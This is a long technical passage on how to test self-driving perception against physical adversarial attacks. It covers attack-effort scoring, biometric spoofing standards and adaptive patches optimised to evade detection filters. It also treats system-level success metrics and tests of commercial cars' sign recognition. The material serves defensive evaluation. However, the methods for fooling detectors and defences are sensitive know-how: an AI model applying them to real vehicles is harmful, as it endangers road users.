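For comparison, *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes a "physical removal attack" in which a laser creates false echoes close to the sensor, making it discard the points from a real obstacle. Suppose an electronics expert (6) needs two months to build and tune the laser (7). The attacker also needs timing details that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), several days beside the route to practise (4) and specialised equipment (4).

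| Factor | Transfer patch on a stop sign | LiDAR removal with a laser |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 7 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 |
| Total in Common Criteria | 11 (Enhanced-Basic) | 24 (High) |
| Total with the ISO/SAE 21434 example values | 11 (high feasibility) | 34 (very low feasibility) |

The ten-point gap between the two totals for the laser comes entirely from elapsed time. If the expert finished in one month instead of two, both standards would give 21 points. Estimates of how long someone will take to build a laser are rarely accurate to within a month, so nobody should put much weight on the exact total.

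The patch score also changes easily. If someone publishes a tool that a merely proficient person can get working within a week, the total drops from 11 to 5. If the attacker has to steal the weights first, the attack requires critical knowledge and the total rises to 22. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an attack that relies on confidential design data about the car scores 13 points more than a version that doesn't. That is enough to move the feasibility rating by two bands, although the harm is the same. Research on transfer attacks can likewise make attacks more feasible by removing the need for inside knowledge.

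All these scores also assume that the attack works. Common Criteria counts the effort of creating an attack and showing that it works on the product. Most transfer patches fail on commercial cars, so a serious attacker might rent the target car model for a few weeks and try different patches. With three months of work (10) and moderate access (4), the patch scores 20 instead of 11.

An organisation can still use the totals to decide which attacks to test for each attacker. Suppose it allows the prankster up to 9 points, the criminal up to 19 and the state any number. It would then include the ready-made patch, at 5 points, in the tests for all three attackers, the home-made patch, at 11, in the tests for the criminal and the state, and the laser only in the tests for the state. Common Criteria works in much the same way. To certify that a product resists a Moderate attacker, evaluators test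 the attacks within that attacker's reach. If they find a weakness that only a stronger attacker could exploit, they report it as a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass.

The cutoff needs some margin. According to the manual, its point values have no mathematical proof behind them, and one weakness can make another easier to exploit. An attacker may therefore be able to combine two attacks that would each exceed their resources alone.

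Effort is also different from likelihood. According to the manual, the probability of an attack is hard to derive from the attacker's motivation, except at the extremes. ISO/SAE 21434 combines an attack's feasibility with the harm it would do, and one of its example formulas for risk is $R = 1 + I \cdot F$, where $I$ is impact and $F$ is feasibility. Neither points table has an entry for concealment. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* proposes adding a factor to the risk formula to account for attacks that evade detection, which seems sensible for a car whose main protection is an alert passenger.

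Testers can build on some existing threat analyses of driving AI. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) mentions one that includes adversarial traffic signs as a scenario, and another that rated exposure and severity for attacks on various driving tasks but did not complete the full procedure.

### How testers of face and fingerprint recognition choose their fakes

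Physical attack testing is already standardised for face and fingerprint recognition. The field uses the term "presentation attacks" for physical attacks such as holding a photograph in front of a phone's camera or pressing a silicone finger onto its fingerprint reader. ISO/IEC 30107-3, first published in 2017 and revised in 2023, sets out how to test for such attacks and report the results.

The standard groups fakes into species. A species contains all the fakes that someone makes by the same method, such as silicone fingers cast from one recipe with different people's prints. For each species, testers calculate the attack presentation classification error rate:

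$$\mathrm{APCER} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Res}_i$$

$N$ is the number of times testers present a fake of that species, and $\mathrm{Res}_i$ is 1 if the system classifies presentation $i$ as an attack and 0 if it classifies it as genuine.

Suppose a face lock accepts none of 150 printed photographs, 3 of 150 videos and 45 of 150 silicone masks. Its average error rate is 10.7%, but its rate for masks is 30%, and a burglar who owns a mask will use it every time. This is why the standard calls for a rate per species, and why the rate for the worst species at a given level of attacker matters more than the average. A separate rate measures how often the system rejects real people as fakes, because otherwise a lock that never opened would get a perfect score.

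ISO/IEC 30107-3 leaves the choice of fakes and the pass mark to certifiers. They grade fakes by the effort needed to make them, much as Common Criteria grades attacks, so the levels they require amount to a threat model. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for log-in standards, uses three levels to certify biometric sensors. Level A fakes, such as a printed photograph or a picture on a phone screen, take a layman less than a day with ordinary equipment. Level B fakes take a proficient person up to a week and include paper masks and fingers made of gelatine or silicone. Level C fakes require an expert, such as a realistic silicone mask of a particular person. A laboratory picks several kinds of fake from each required level to suit the sensor, and makes them for a group of test subjects.

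Carmakers could adopt most of this. They could report separate error rates for patches, projected light and laser spoofing, grade each attack by the effort it takes, and count how often a defence makes the car brake for an ordinary sign. Their job is harder, though, because a car has to recognise signs from many distances and in all weathers, whereas a fingerprint reader works under nearly constant conditions. A phone can also reject a suspicious face and ask for a passcode, but a car at 30 mph has to respond to a suspicious sign within a second or two.

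### The argument for the strongest published attack

Many researchers would skip the grading and test a system against the strongest attack in the literature. The argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker chooses the attack, so the system is only as safe as its worst case.
2. Attackers can read published research, so the worst case is at least as bad as the strongest published attack.
3. A system that withstands the strongest attack also withstands the weaker ones.
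4. Testers can tell which published attack is the strongest.

If all four premises hold, one attack per system is enough, and anything else wastes money.

The first two are mostly right. An attacker's choice is limited by a budget, but testing against the worst attack within that budget is still better than averaging over random attacks. As for reading research, evaluators at the upper levels of Common Criteria are expected to search conference proceedings and university theses for attacks, on the assumption that attackers will do the same.

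The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out that each new gradient-based attack appears to outperform its predecessors, but that researchers compare them under different set-ups and with different numbers of calls to the model. Wang and colleagues' tests of three sign-hiding attacks on commercial cars show how misleading published rankings can be. FTE had the best published record, with an 89.8% success rate when transferred to other models, and had already fooled one commercial car. It failed on all four cars in their tests. RP₂, a sticker attack from 2018, had a published transfer rate of only 18.9%, yet one version of it hid the stop sign from one of the cars in all three runs. A tester who had used only the attack with the best published record would have missed that car's vulnerability.

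The third premise depends on attacks lying on a single scale, so that a system that withstands the strongest attack also withstands the rest. RP₂ and FTE are a counterexample even though they are similar, and the premise fails completely for cruder attacks.

### Cones and cardboard boxes

Apruzzese and colleagues question whether attackers use optimised patterns at all. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found decades-old evasion techniques.

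They also studied a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to systems that detect intruders in computer networks, where an outsider has neither the gradients nor a way to query the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) goes through well-known "real-world" attacks on AI and lists reasons to discount them. For example, in some cases academics attacked a real product without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to.

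This evidence comes mostly from websites and networks, but there are also physical examples. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo robotaxis. The cars stopped, switched on their hazard lights and stayed put until somebody removed the cone. The activists were protesting against plans to allow more robotaxis on the city's streets, and they could find cones at nearby roadworks.

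Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, tells another story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA had trained a system to detect approaching people by observing a group of Marines for several days. DARPA then challenged eight of the Marines to reach the sensor without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. This is an anecdote rather than a published experiment.

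For the stop sign, Hamon and Junklewitz also suggest that modifying a sign at random might have a similar effect to their patches. If so, a rational attacker would do that instead of spending a month on the patches.

The objection is a good argument for testing crude attacks but a much weaker one for testing only those, partly because the lack of known incidents proves little. A patch on a stop sign resembles graffiti, so an investigator who finds that a car missed the sign has no obvious reason to suspect an attack. When Apruzzese and colleagues consider whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

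Phishing is also a poor guide to how easily attackers can test their attacks on cars. An outsider may have no way to query a network's intrusion detector, but anyone can rent a car and drive it past an adversarial patch.

More importantly, crude and optimised attacks expose different flaws. The car with the cone detected that something was wrong and stopped, as its designers intended, but could not deal with the obstruction by itself. The cone probably didn't fool any detector, and testing with patches would not have revealed this flaw. The Marines exposed a gap in the training data, which contained people walking but no moving fir trees. Engineers can fill such a gap with more varied data. A patch, however, exploits the way the trained model combines pixels, so a model that has learnt to recognise somersaults can still miss a patched sign.

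Attackers also adapt to what works. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker picks the easiest strategy that achieves the goal. Once an operator has fixed the easiest attacks, the next easiest becomes attractive, and public code can make it easier still. Crude attacks also can't achieve every goal. For example, an attacker who can stop a self-driving cash transport with a traffic cone would need a more sophisticated attack to lead it quietly to a warehouse.

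### Defences that have learnt the test

Suppose a carmaker keeps 20 patches as its attack suite. The patches hide the stop sign from the detector in 80% of test runs, so the engineers add pictures of them to the training data and retrain it. The patches now succeed in 5% of runs. Management will naturally conclude that the detector has become much safer.

It may have learnt little more than to recognise 20 patches. There is also a less obvious problem. The team optimised the patches against the old weights. Against the new weights they are only transfer attacks, with the old detector as the surrogate, so some of them would have failed after any retraining. To measure the real gain, the team has to optimise fresh patches against the new detector. If those succeed in 60% of runs, retraining has cut the success rate by 20 percentage points, not 75. (These numbers are made up, but the direction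 of the error isn't.)

Hamon and Junklewitz write that for sign recognition, mitigation is only partly possible and effectively works only against attacks known at training time. For LiDAR, *Navigating Threats* similarly reports that defences against laser spoofing and hidden objects did not work against the removal attack. A laboratory that had tested only the older attacks would not have discovered this.

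An adaptive attack avoids the problem because the tester redesigns it with knowledge of the defence. Consider a filter that inspects each camera picture and gives it a suspicion score $D$, which rises when part of the picture looks like a patch. An ordinary patch only has to fool the detector $f$. An adaptive patch has to fool the detector and keep the suspicion score low, so the tester minimises both at once:

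$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,J(f(x+\delta),\,y^*) + c\,D(x+\delta)\,\big]$$

As before, $\delta$ is the pattern, $x$ is a picture of the sign, and $J$ is low when the detector gives the output $y^*$ that the attacker wants. The number $c$ sets how much weight the tester gives to evading the filter. Raising $c$ usually makes the patch harder for the filter to detect but less effective against the detector, so the tester tries several values to find the best compromise.

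A filter can look much more effective in a fixed test than in an adaptive one. For example, an ordinary patch might fool the detector in 90% of runs, but the filter might catch it in 95%. If the two are independent, the attack succeeds in $0.9 \times 0.05$, or 4.5%, of runs. An adaptive patch might fool the detector in only 60% of runs but evade the filter in 80%, so it would succeed in 48%.

Some defences have no usable gradient, for example because they resize the picture at random. The tester can then average over many random resizings, or replace the step that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation while optimising. Other defences pass the picture through a generative model meant to remove the attacker's pattern. That model is also a neural network, so an attacker can try to mislead it along with the detector. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues examined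 13 published defences and defeated them all, although most had come with an adaptive evaluation of some kind. Those were digital attacks on image classifiers, which are easier than attacks on a road, but the result suggests that developers tend not to try hard enough to break their own defences.

Adaptive attacks don't always need a formula. The essential step is working out what the defense can't detect, and the frustum attack came from doing this for a check between camera and LiDAR.

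For an adaptive test, the tester needs to know exactly how the defence works and, for a neural network, usually needs its weights. This makes the test hard for an outsider but fairly easy for the manufacturer. An adaptive attack may still fail just because the tester was unskilled. The tester can check for this by running the same attack with the defence switched off. If it still fails, it was too weak to test the defence.

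### Attacks without public code

A tester needs more than a paper's abstract to run the attack it describes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that source code had been released for only half of them.

Wang and colleagues wanted to test the sign-hiding attacks most likely to work on commercial cars, and found three that had transferred between models in physical tests. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt all three from the papers, consulting the original authors each time. They then compared their copies with the published results, using the same surrogate models and distances.

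| Attack | Success rate in the original paper | Success rate of the rebuilt attack |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

Two of the copies came close to the originals, and the rebuilt SIB was considerably stronger. Wang and colleagues attributed the differences mostly to settings and data they could not match exactly. Without this comparison, a manufacturer could not tell whether the attacks' later failures on commercial cars were due to robust cars or badly copied patches.

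An attack can be hard to reproduce even when its code is public. GRAPHITE came with code, but Hamon and Junklewitz had to fix technical faults in it and found settings there that the paper didn't mention. They ended up writing their own version. Under simulated changes in viewpoint and lighting, patches from their version fooled the classifier 75.4% of the time, compared with 77.5% in the original work. With a different set of simulated changes, the rate fell to 55.0%. The attack seems to have been tuned to its own test conditions, as a defence can be.

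These are reasons to change "strongest published attack" to "strongest attack that the testers can reproduce". The testers should first run the attack against the research model from the original paper. If its success rate is within a few percentage points of the published rate, they can try it on the car. If the rate is far lower, a failed attack on the car is little evidence that the car can resist the published attack.

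### A rule for selecting attacks

A reasonable minimum is a set of crude attacks, the strongest reproducible attack on each sensor, and one adaptive attack on each defence. If an attack takes more effort than the most capable attacker in the threat model can put in, the organisation leaves it out of the tests and records it as a residual risk.

For example, a car with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar might have two defences: a filter for suspicious patches and a check that the camera and LiDAR agree.

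| Part of the rule | Attacks on this car | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Crude attacks | A bag over the stop sign, random stickers on it, tape on the lens, a cone on the bonnet, a pedestrian under a cardboard box, a picture of a pedestrian on a screen | 6 |
| Strongest reproducible attack per sensor | A patch for the camera, laser spoofing for the LiDAR, a false echo for the radar | 3 |
| One adaptive attack per defence | A patch optimised against the detector and filter together, a frustum attack on the camera-LiDAR check | 2 |

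Eleven attacks are a manageable number to test, although each needs many runs at different distances and in different conditions. The crude ones cost almost nothing, so there is little reason to omit them. It also helps to have testers who know nothing about neural networks design these crude attacks, because an expert in gradients may not think of one like the fir tree.

To find the strongest attack on a sensor, the testers should run several candidates against their own system under identical conditions and keep the most successful one. Published success rates can help them choose the candidates but, as FTE showed, not identify the strongest. If they can't find an attack on a sensor that they can reproduce, the organisation has to commission one or state openly that it hasn't tested that sensor.

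One adaptive attack per defence is the bare minimum, because a determined attacker would try several. If the budget allows for another, a different team should design it, since the first team is likely to repeat its own assumptions. Each added defence requires at least one more attack, and this extra testing should be considered before buying the defence.

If a robot uses a vision-language model, its camera needs to be tested against two optimised attacks, a patch and a text sign. Including a few hand-written signs among the crude attacks is no substitute for the optimised sign, because in the CHAI experiments plain wording often failed where optimised wording and colours succeeded.

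## When an attack counts as successful: the model and the whole system

The success rate of an attack depends on what the tester counts. Most researchers count model-level success, where the AI model gives a wrong output, usually in a single camera frame. If a detector misses a patched stop sign in 60 of 100 frames, the model-level success rate is 60%. System-level success means that the whole vehicle does the wrong thing, such as driving over the stop line. Testers count it once per approach, because the car either stops in time or doesn't. A car whose detector misses the sign in 60% of frames may stop every time or never, depending on where on the road the misses occur.

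### Missed frames and missed stops

In 2023, Wang and colleagues pointed out that researchers had evaluated all the published attacks on stop signs only at the model level. They took the detection rates from their roadside videos, simulated the rest of the car, and drove the simulated car towards the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph. They ran each setting ten times and counted a run as a violation if the car crossed the stop line. None of the original attacks caused a violation, although the best had a model-level success rate of 71.2%.

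That 71.2%, for the sticker attack RP₂ on the detector YOLO v2, is itself misleading. It averages nine stretches of road between 45 m and 4 m from the sign, and beyond 20 m YOLO v2 could not find even a clean sign. The same calculation gives 66.4% for a sign with no stickers. A model-level rate therefore means little without the rate for a clean sign.

The attacks failed because the tracker already had the sign in memory when the car had to brake. Shen and colleagues had also seen this effect in their simulations.

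Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to fit the way a car approaches a sign. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ is $s = fL/D$ pixels wide in the picture, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If the car drives at constant speed, the share of frames that show the sign at a given size is

$$p(s) \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

The camera therefore records about four times as many frames in which the sign is around 50 pixels wide as frames in which it is around 100. Earlier attackers had trained their patches on all sizes equally. The researchers also limited the training to distances between the farthest point at which the detector finds a clean sign and the point where the car has to start braking, because any misses after that come too late to matter.

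| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original patch | Violations, original patch | Frames missed, redesigned patch | Violations, redesigned patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The share of missed frames rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points, but the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average. An attack can still fail if it works poorly over one stretch of road. At 25 mph, the redesigned patch for YOLO v5 caused no violations at first, because it worked in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 m. The single violation in the table came from a later version with a smoother pattern.

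The zero violation rates for the original patches also depend on how hard the car brakes. With gentle braking of 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, the original FTE patch caused violations in 20% of runs when the tracker dropped a sign after six misses, and in 50% when it dropped it after five. Under hard braking, the patch caused none. A car that brakes gently has to start braking farther from the sign, where the patch works better.

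The gap between success against the model and success against the whole system is smaller for some targets. The researchers also simulated a printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from the detector. The original pattern caused a collision in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, and the redesigned one in 82%.

The simulation may underestimate how well all these attacks work, because it discarded detections independently. Real misses tend to come in streaks, which is what makes a tracker drop a sign.

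### Thirty combinations on a car park roof

For their later study of commercial cars, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four vehicles and set up signs on the roof of a car park. The cars came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They had agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested, so they call them C1 to C4. They drove each car towards a sign at 5 mph from about 50 m away on sunny afternoons, using a light meter to check that the light stayed similar.

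The researchers had no access to the detectors' output, so they counted success at the system level. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. A driver needs to see a stop sign on the display before the car passes the sign. A speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, and the cars displayed it only when they were halfway past.

C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers rebuilt three attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, and designed each on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. This gave six patches to test against each function, or 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each combination three times.

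All the cars displayed the clean signs in every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. Both successes were against C2's stop sign recognition, one with RP₂ designed on Faster R-CNN and the other with SIB designed on YOLO v5. The average success rate is therefore 2/30, or 6.67%.

The 51.6% in the original papers is a share of frames, while the 6.67% in the tests on cars is a share of whole approaches, so the drop does not mean that commercial detectors are eight times as robust as research models. To measure the effect of this difference, Wang and colleagues ran printed patches against six other research models. The patches hid the stop sign in 39.1% of frames on average, which the researchers converted to an estimated rate of 12.6% per approach. Much of the gap would therefore exist even if the commercial detectors were no better.

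### A sign stored until the car has passed it

The conversion assumes that the car has what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. Such a car stores each sign it detects, along with the sign's position, until it has driven past the sign.

Wang and colleagues discovered this by parking the car, showing it a sign for one second and then hiding the sign. After waiting 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. If the car had stored a speed limit, it appeared on the display at that point. A stored stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed. The researchers repeated the test with the sign shown for three seconds and with waits of 20 and 40 seconds.

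Unlike C1, which never kept the sign, C2, C3 and C4 kept it in every run, even when it was shown for only one second and the car then waited 60 seconds. An ordinary tracker usually drops a missing object within three seconds, but these three cars behaved as if no number of misses would make them drop a sign.

This memory makes a patch much less useful, because one brief detection of the sign anywhere along the approach defeats it. But it cannot explain the whole result, since all six patches failed against C1, which has no such memory, and two worked against C2, which does. The detectors themselves must also differ, and Wang and colleagues present the memory only as one potential major factor. They could rule out digital maps as an explanation, because no map could have included signs that the researchers had just put up on a roof.

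### Hiding a sign and making one appear

If the car remembers the signs it detects, an attack that hides a sign is harder, because it has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. Memory makes it easier to have the car detect a sign that isn't there, because that attack has to succeed only once.

Suppose an attack never works on the first half of the approach and always works on the second half. Its model-level success rate is 50%. If it is a hiding attack, the car detects the sign in the first half and stores it, so the system-level rate is 0%. If it is an appearing attack, the car stores the false sign in the second half, so the system-level rate is 100%.

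Wang and colleagues turned this into two metrics, which let researchers without a fleet of cars estimate system-level success from frame counts. They divide the distance $d$ over which the detector can see the sign into $k$ equal bands and measure the attack's frame-by-frame success rate $f^i$ in each band $i$. The car drives at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to store a sign. Driving through one band takes $d/(kv)$ seconds and so gives the car $d/(kvt)$ chances to store the sign. The estimates for hiding attacks (HA) and appearing attacks (AA) are

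$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{k}\left(f_{HA}^{\,i}\right)^{d/(kvt)}$$

$$\mathrm{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-f_{AA}^{\,i}\right)^{d/(kvt)}$$

The first formula is the probability that the attack succeeds at every chance, and the second is the probability that it succeeds at least once. If both attacks have the same success rate in each band, an appearing attack is therefore at least as likely to succeed as a hiding attack.

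The effect is easier to see if the success rate $p$ is the same at every distance. With $n$ independent chances to detect the sign, a hiding attack succeeds with probability $p^n$ and an appearing attack with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For $n = 10$:

| Success at each chance | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
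| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

A hiding attack needs a 93% success rate at each opportunity to have an even chance of fooling the car, while an appearing attack needs only 7%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A patch that suits a certain car and light will probably work at most distances, and one that doesn't will probably fail at most of them. If all ten chances succeeded or failed together, a patch with $p = 0.9$ would hide the sign in 90% of approaches instead of 35%. Most patches probably fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme. In the tests on commercial cars, every combination succeeded in all three runs or in none, which suggests that the match between patch and car matters more than luck. SysHA may therefore make hiding attacks look weaker than they are.

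Model-level and system-level metrics can also rank attacks in opposite orders. SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. In white-box tests, the hiding version had about three times the model-level success rate of the appearing one, but the estimated system-level rates are 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. For transfer attacks, the system-level rates are 12.4% and 64.2%. The white-box hiding attacks RP₂ and FTE do even worse. From model level to system level, RP₂ drops from 56.8% to 6.6% and FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%. FTE's main weakness is the stretch from 15 to 20 m, where it hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames.

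Some refinements of attacks also add little to their success against the whole system. One technique raised the model-level success rate of an appearing attack by 22 percentage points, but the estimated system-level rate was already 98.2% without it and rose only to 100%.

The same asymmetry applies to defences. A filter may only need to make a patch fail at one point on the approach for the system to detect the stop sign, while a filter against false signs has to work all the way. When an attack turns one sign into another, the outcome depends on whether a later reading overwrites the stored one, a question Wang and colleagues left for future research.

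### The average attack and the worst one

The figure of 6.67% describes a sample of 30 combinations that the researchers put together. It is not the risk to any particular driver. If $s_j$ is the success rate of combination $j$, the average and the worst case are

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{j=1}^{30} s_j = 6.67\%, \qquad s_{\max} = \max_j s_j = 100\%$$

The same 90 runs give several other answers, depending on the question.

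| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the combinations worked? | 2 of 30 | 6.67% |
| How many functions could at least one of the patches defeat? | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| How likely is a patch picked at random to hide a stop sign from C2? | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| How often did the best patch hide a stop sign from C2? | 3 of 3 runs | 100% |

The average also depends on which combinations the researchers chose. Leaving out C2 would have made it zero, and adding ten more weak attacks would have lowered it without making any car safer.

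The last row matters to someone who owns a C2, at least if the attacker can choose the patch, which is quite easy to do. According to Wang and colleagues, testing 14 signs three times each took a little over two hours per car model, so a criminal with a rented C2 could find a working patch in an afternoon.

The average is more relevant to an attacker who can't choose the car. A prankster who sticks one patch on a street sign affects only the passing cars that are vulnerable to it. Even then, the average should be weighted by how common each model is on that street, but this one weights 30 combinations equally.

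A manufacturer needs the worst case for each function of each car it sells. It can use the average to compare two versions of its software if it uses the same attack suite for both.

### What the tests on commercial cars leave open

Three runs per combination are too few for a precise estimate of the success rate, even when the result is 0% or 100%. An attack that works half the time would succeed in all three runs in one of eight such tests. Wang and colleagues considered 30 runs per combination, but that would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed too much in the meantime.

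The speed of 5 mph probably helped the cars with a spatial memory. If such a car needs a second to store a sign, it has about 22 chances to do so over 50 m at 5 mph, but fewer than four at 30 mph. If a patch has a 90% probability of blocking each chance, the formula gives it a 9% probability of hiding the sign at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. Hiding attacks might therefore work better in traffic than on the roof, unless speed and weather weaken the patch in other ways.

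The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all the cars that five brands sold that year, based on evidence from at most one model per brand.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a newer test on commercial cars, using the opposite kind of attack. The attack, DiffSign, makes a car report a sign that isn't there. The researchers drove two production cars past their fake signs on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each set-up. They cleared the car's memory between runs so that a sign stored in one run couldn't count as a success in the next. In 97% of runs, the display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning.

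The contrast between 97% and 6.67% fits the prediction that memory helps appearing attacks and hinders hiding attacks. The two studies used different cars, signs and attack methods, so the contrast doesn't prove the prediction. A manufacturer whose cars withstand every hiding patch still has to test for false signs.

Both studies also tracked the effects of the attacks only as far as the dashboard display, and neither measured what the car would do if it controlled its own brakes. A driver may still see a stop sign that the dashboard doesn't show, and a false speed limit is harmless if nothing acts on it.

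### Closed-loop tests of whole drives

To measure that, testers need a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. If an attack makes the car drift left, the camera's next picture shows the road from farther left, and the car may correct the error or make it worse. In an open-loop test, the system's output has no effect on the next picture.

A test on a real vehicle isn't necessarily closed-loop. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran planning models on an Audi Q8 in real traffic without connecting the models' output to the controls. In a digital attack, they made small changes directly to the list of numbers that describes the car's surroundings, which moved the end of the planned path by up to about 8 m. This result doesn't show whether the car would have hit anything.

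Open-loop results can be misleading. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) retrained two end-to-end driving models on various sets of dangerous scenes, without any physical attacks. One set gave DiffusionDrive, one of the two models, its lowest open-loop collision rate, but in closed-loop tests it then crashed in 38.8% of runs, up from 37.5% before the retraining.

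A loose definition of success causes similar trouble. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that a patch designed to cause collisions had a 100% success rate against four end-to-end models on one recorded drive. The collision rate of the two most affected models rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. A patch with a random texture also scored 100% against one of the models without changing its collision rate, so the success criterion was too easy to meet.

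In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) measured whole drives in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, using its driving score. This score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Each collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, a collision with a pedestrian by 0.5 and a missed stop sign by 0.8. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores $100 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 36$.

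Without an attack, a model called Transfuser scored 100. The researchers blurred its camera images to imitate the effect of sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser. The score fell to 0.13 when they blurred every frame, and to 36 when they blurred only one frame in 11. Simulated electromagnetic interference had less consistent effects. With interference in every fourth frame, Transfuser scored 13 at low severity and 100 at high severity. The researchers suspect that the effect depends largely on whether the distortion covers something important in the image.

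A second model, Interfuser, has a safety controller that overrides risky commands, and its score generally fell less under attack. It scored only 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it scored 100 under three of the nine interference settings. All these results come from a single simulated route of 1,130 m, so part of the variation is probably chance.

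The driving score also doesn't show what went wrong. Transfuser scored 0.26 under severe continuous interference and almost the same under continuous blur. Under interference, it got stuck after about 3 m without committing any infractions. Under blur, it covered 65% of the route and must have committed about ten infractions to score so low. It was a danger to other people only under blur. A manufacturer should therefore report collisions, missed stops and blocked journeys separately.

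*ReasonBreak* (2026) supports this with closed-loop attacks on Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, two driving models that also produce written reasoning. The effect on safety depended on the model and the type of incident. Alpamayo1.5 often left the road even without an attack. Attacking a drive that is already unstable can replace one failure with another, so counting only one type of incident could make the attack look like an improvement.

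In all these cases, model-level success overstates what an attack achieves, or at least is a poor measure of it. The route-hijacking attack by Sun and colleagues is an exception. They counted a hijack as successful if the victim came within about 6 m of the attacker's destination within ten minutes. They also checked whether the victim steered in the intended direction each time the display switched to a new pattern. It did so in only 73.3% of cases for one driving model and 78.8% for the other, yet 87% of the hijacks succeeded for each, because the attacker can correct a failed pattern with the next one. Success fell as the routes got longer, from 25 of 26 hijacks with one junction to 20 of 26 with three. Some hijacks failed because the simulator crashed, so those failures aren't evidence that the victim can resist the attack.

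## Why results differ between the laboratory and the field

Pasting a patch into a photograph takes almost no effort, while driving a real car past a printed one requires a track, a crew and decent weather. An organisation will therefore want to do most of its testing on a computer, and it needs to know how far to trust the results. Four things change between the computer and a public road: a printer turns the image into an object, a real sensor replaces a simulated one, the vehicle starts to move, and testing shifts from a controlled site to ordinary traffic. Attack success rates usually fall along the way, but any of these changes can also raise them.

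### From digital image to printed object

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how printing affects a patch. They used two standard attacks to design patches for five objects, including a stop sign and a car. They pasted each patch into a picture of its object. Then they printed the patch as a sticker on an industrial printer costing about $35,000, stuck it on the real object and photographed the object from half a metre away. The table gives the detectors' average confidence, where 1 means the detector is certain the object is there.

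| | DPatch on YOLO v3 | Robust DPatch on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Patch pasted into the picture | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Same patch, printed | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Averaged over both detectors, the digital patches lowered confidence by 0.31 and the printed ones by 0.07, less than a quarter as much. Even the digital patches were not very strong, since both of their average scores were still high enough for a detector with the common threshold of 0.5 to report an object.

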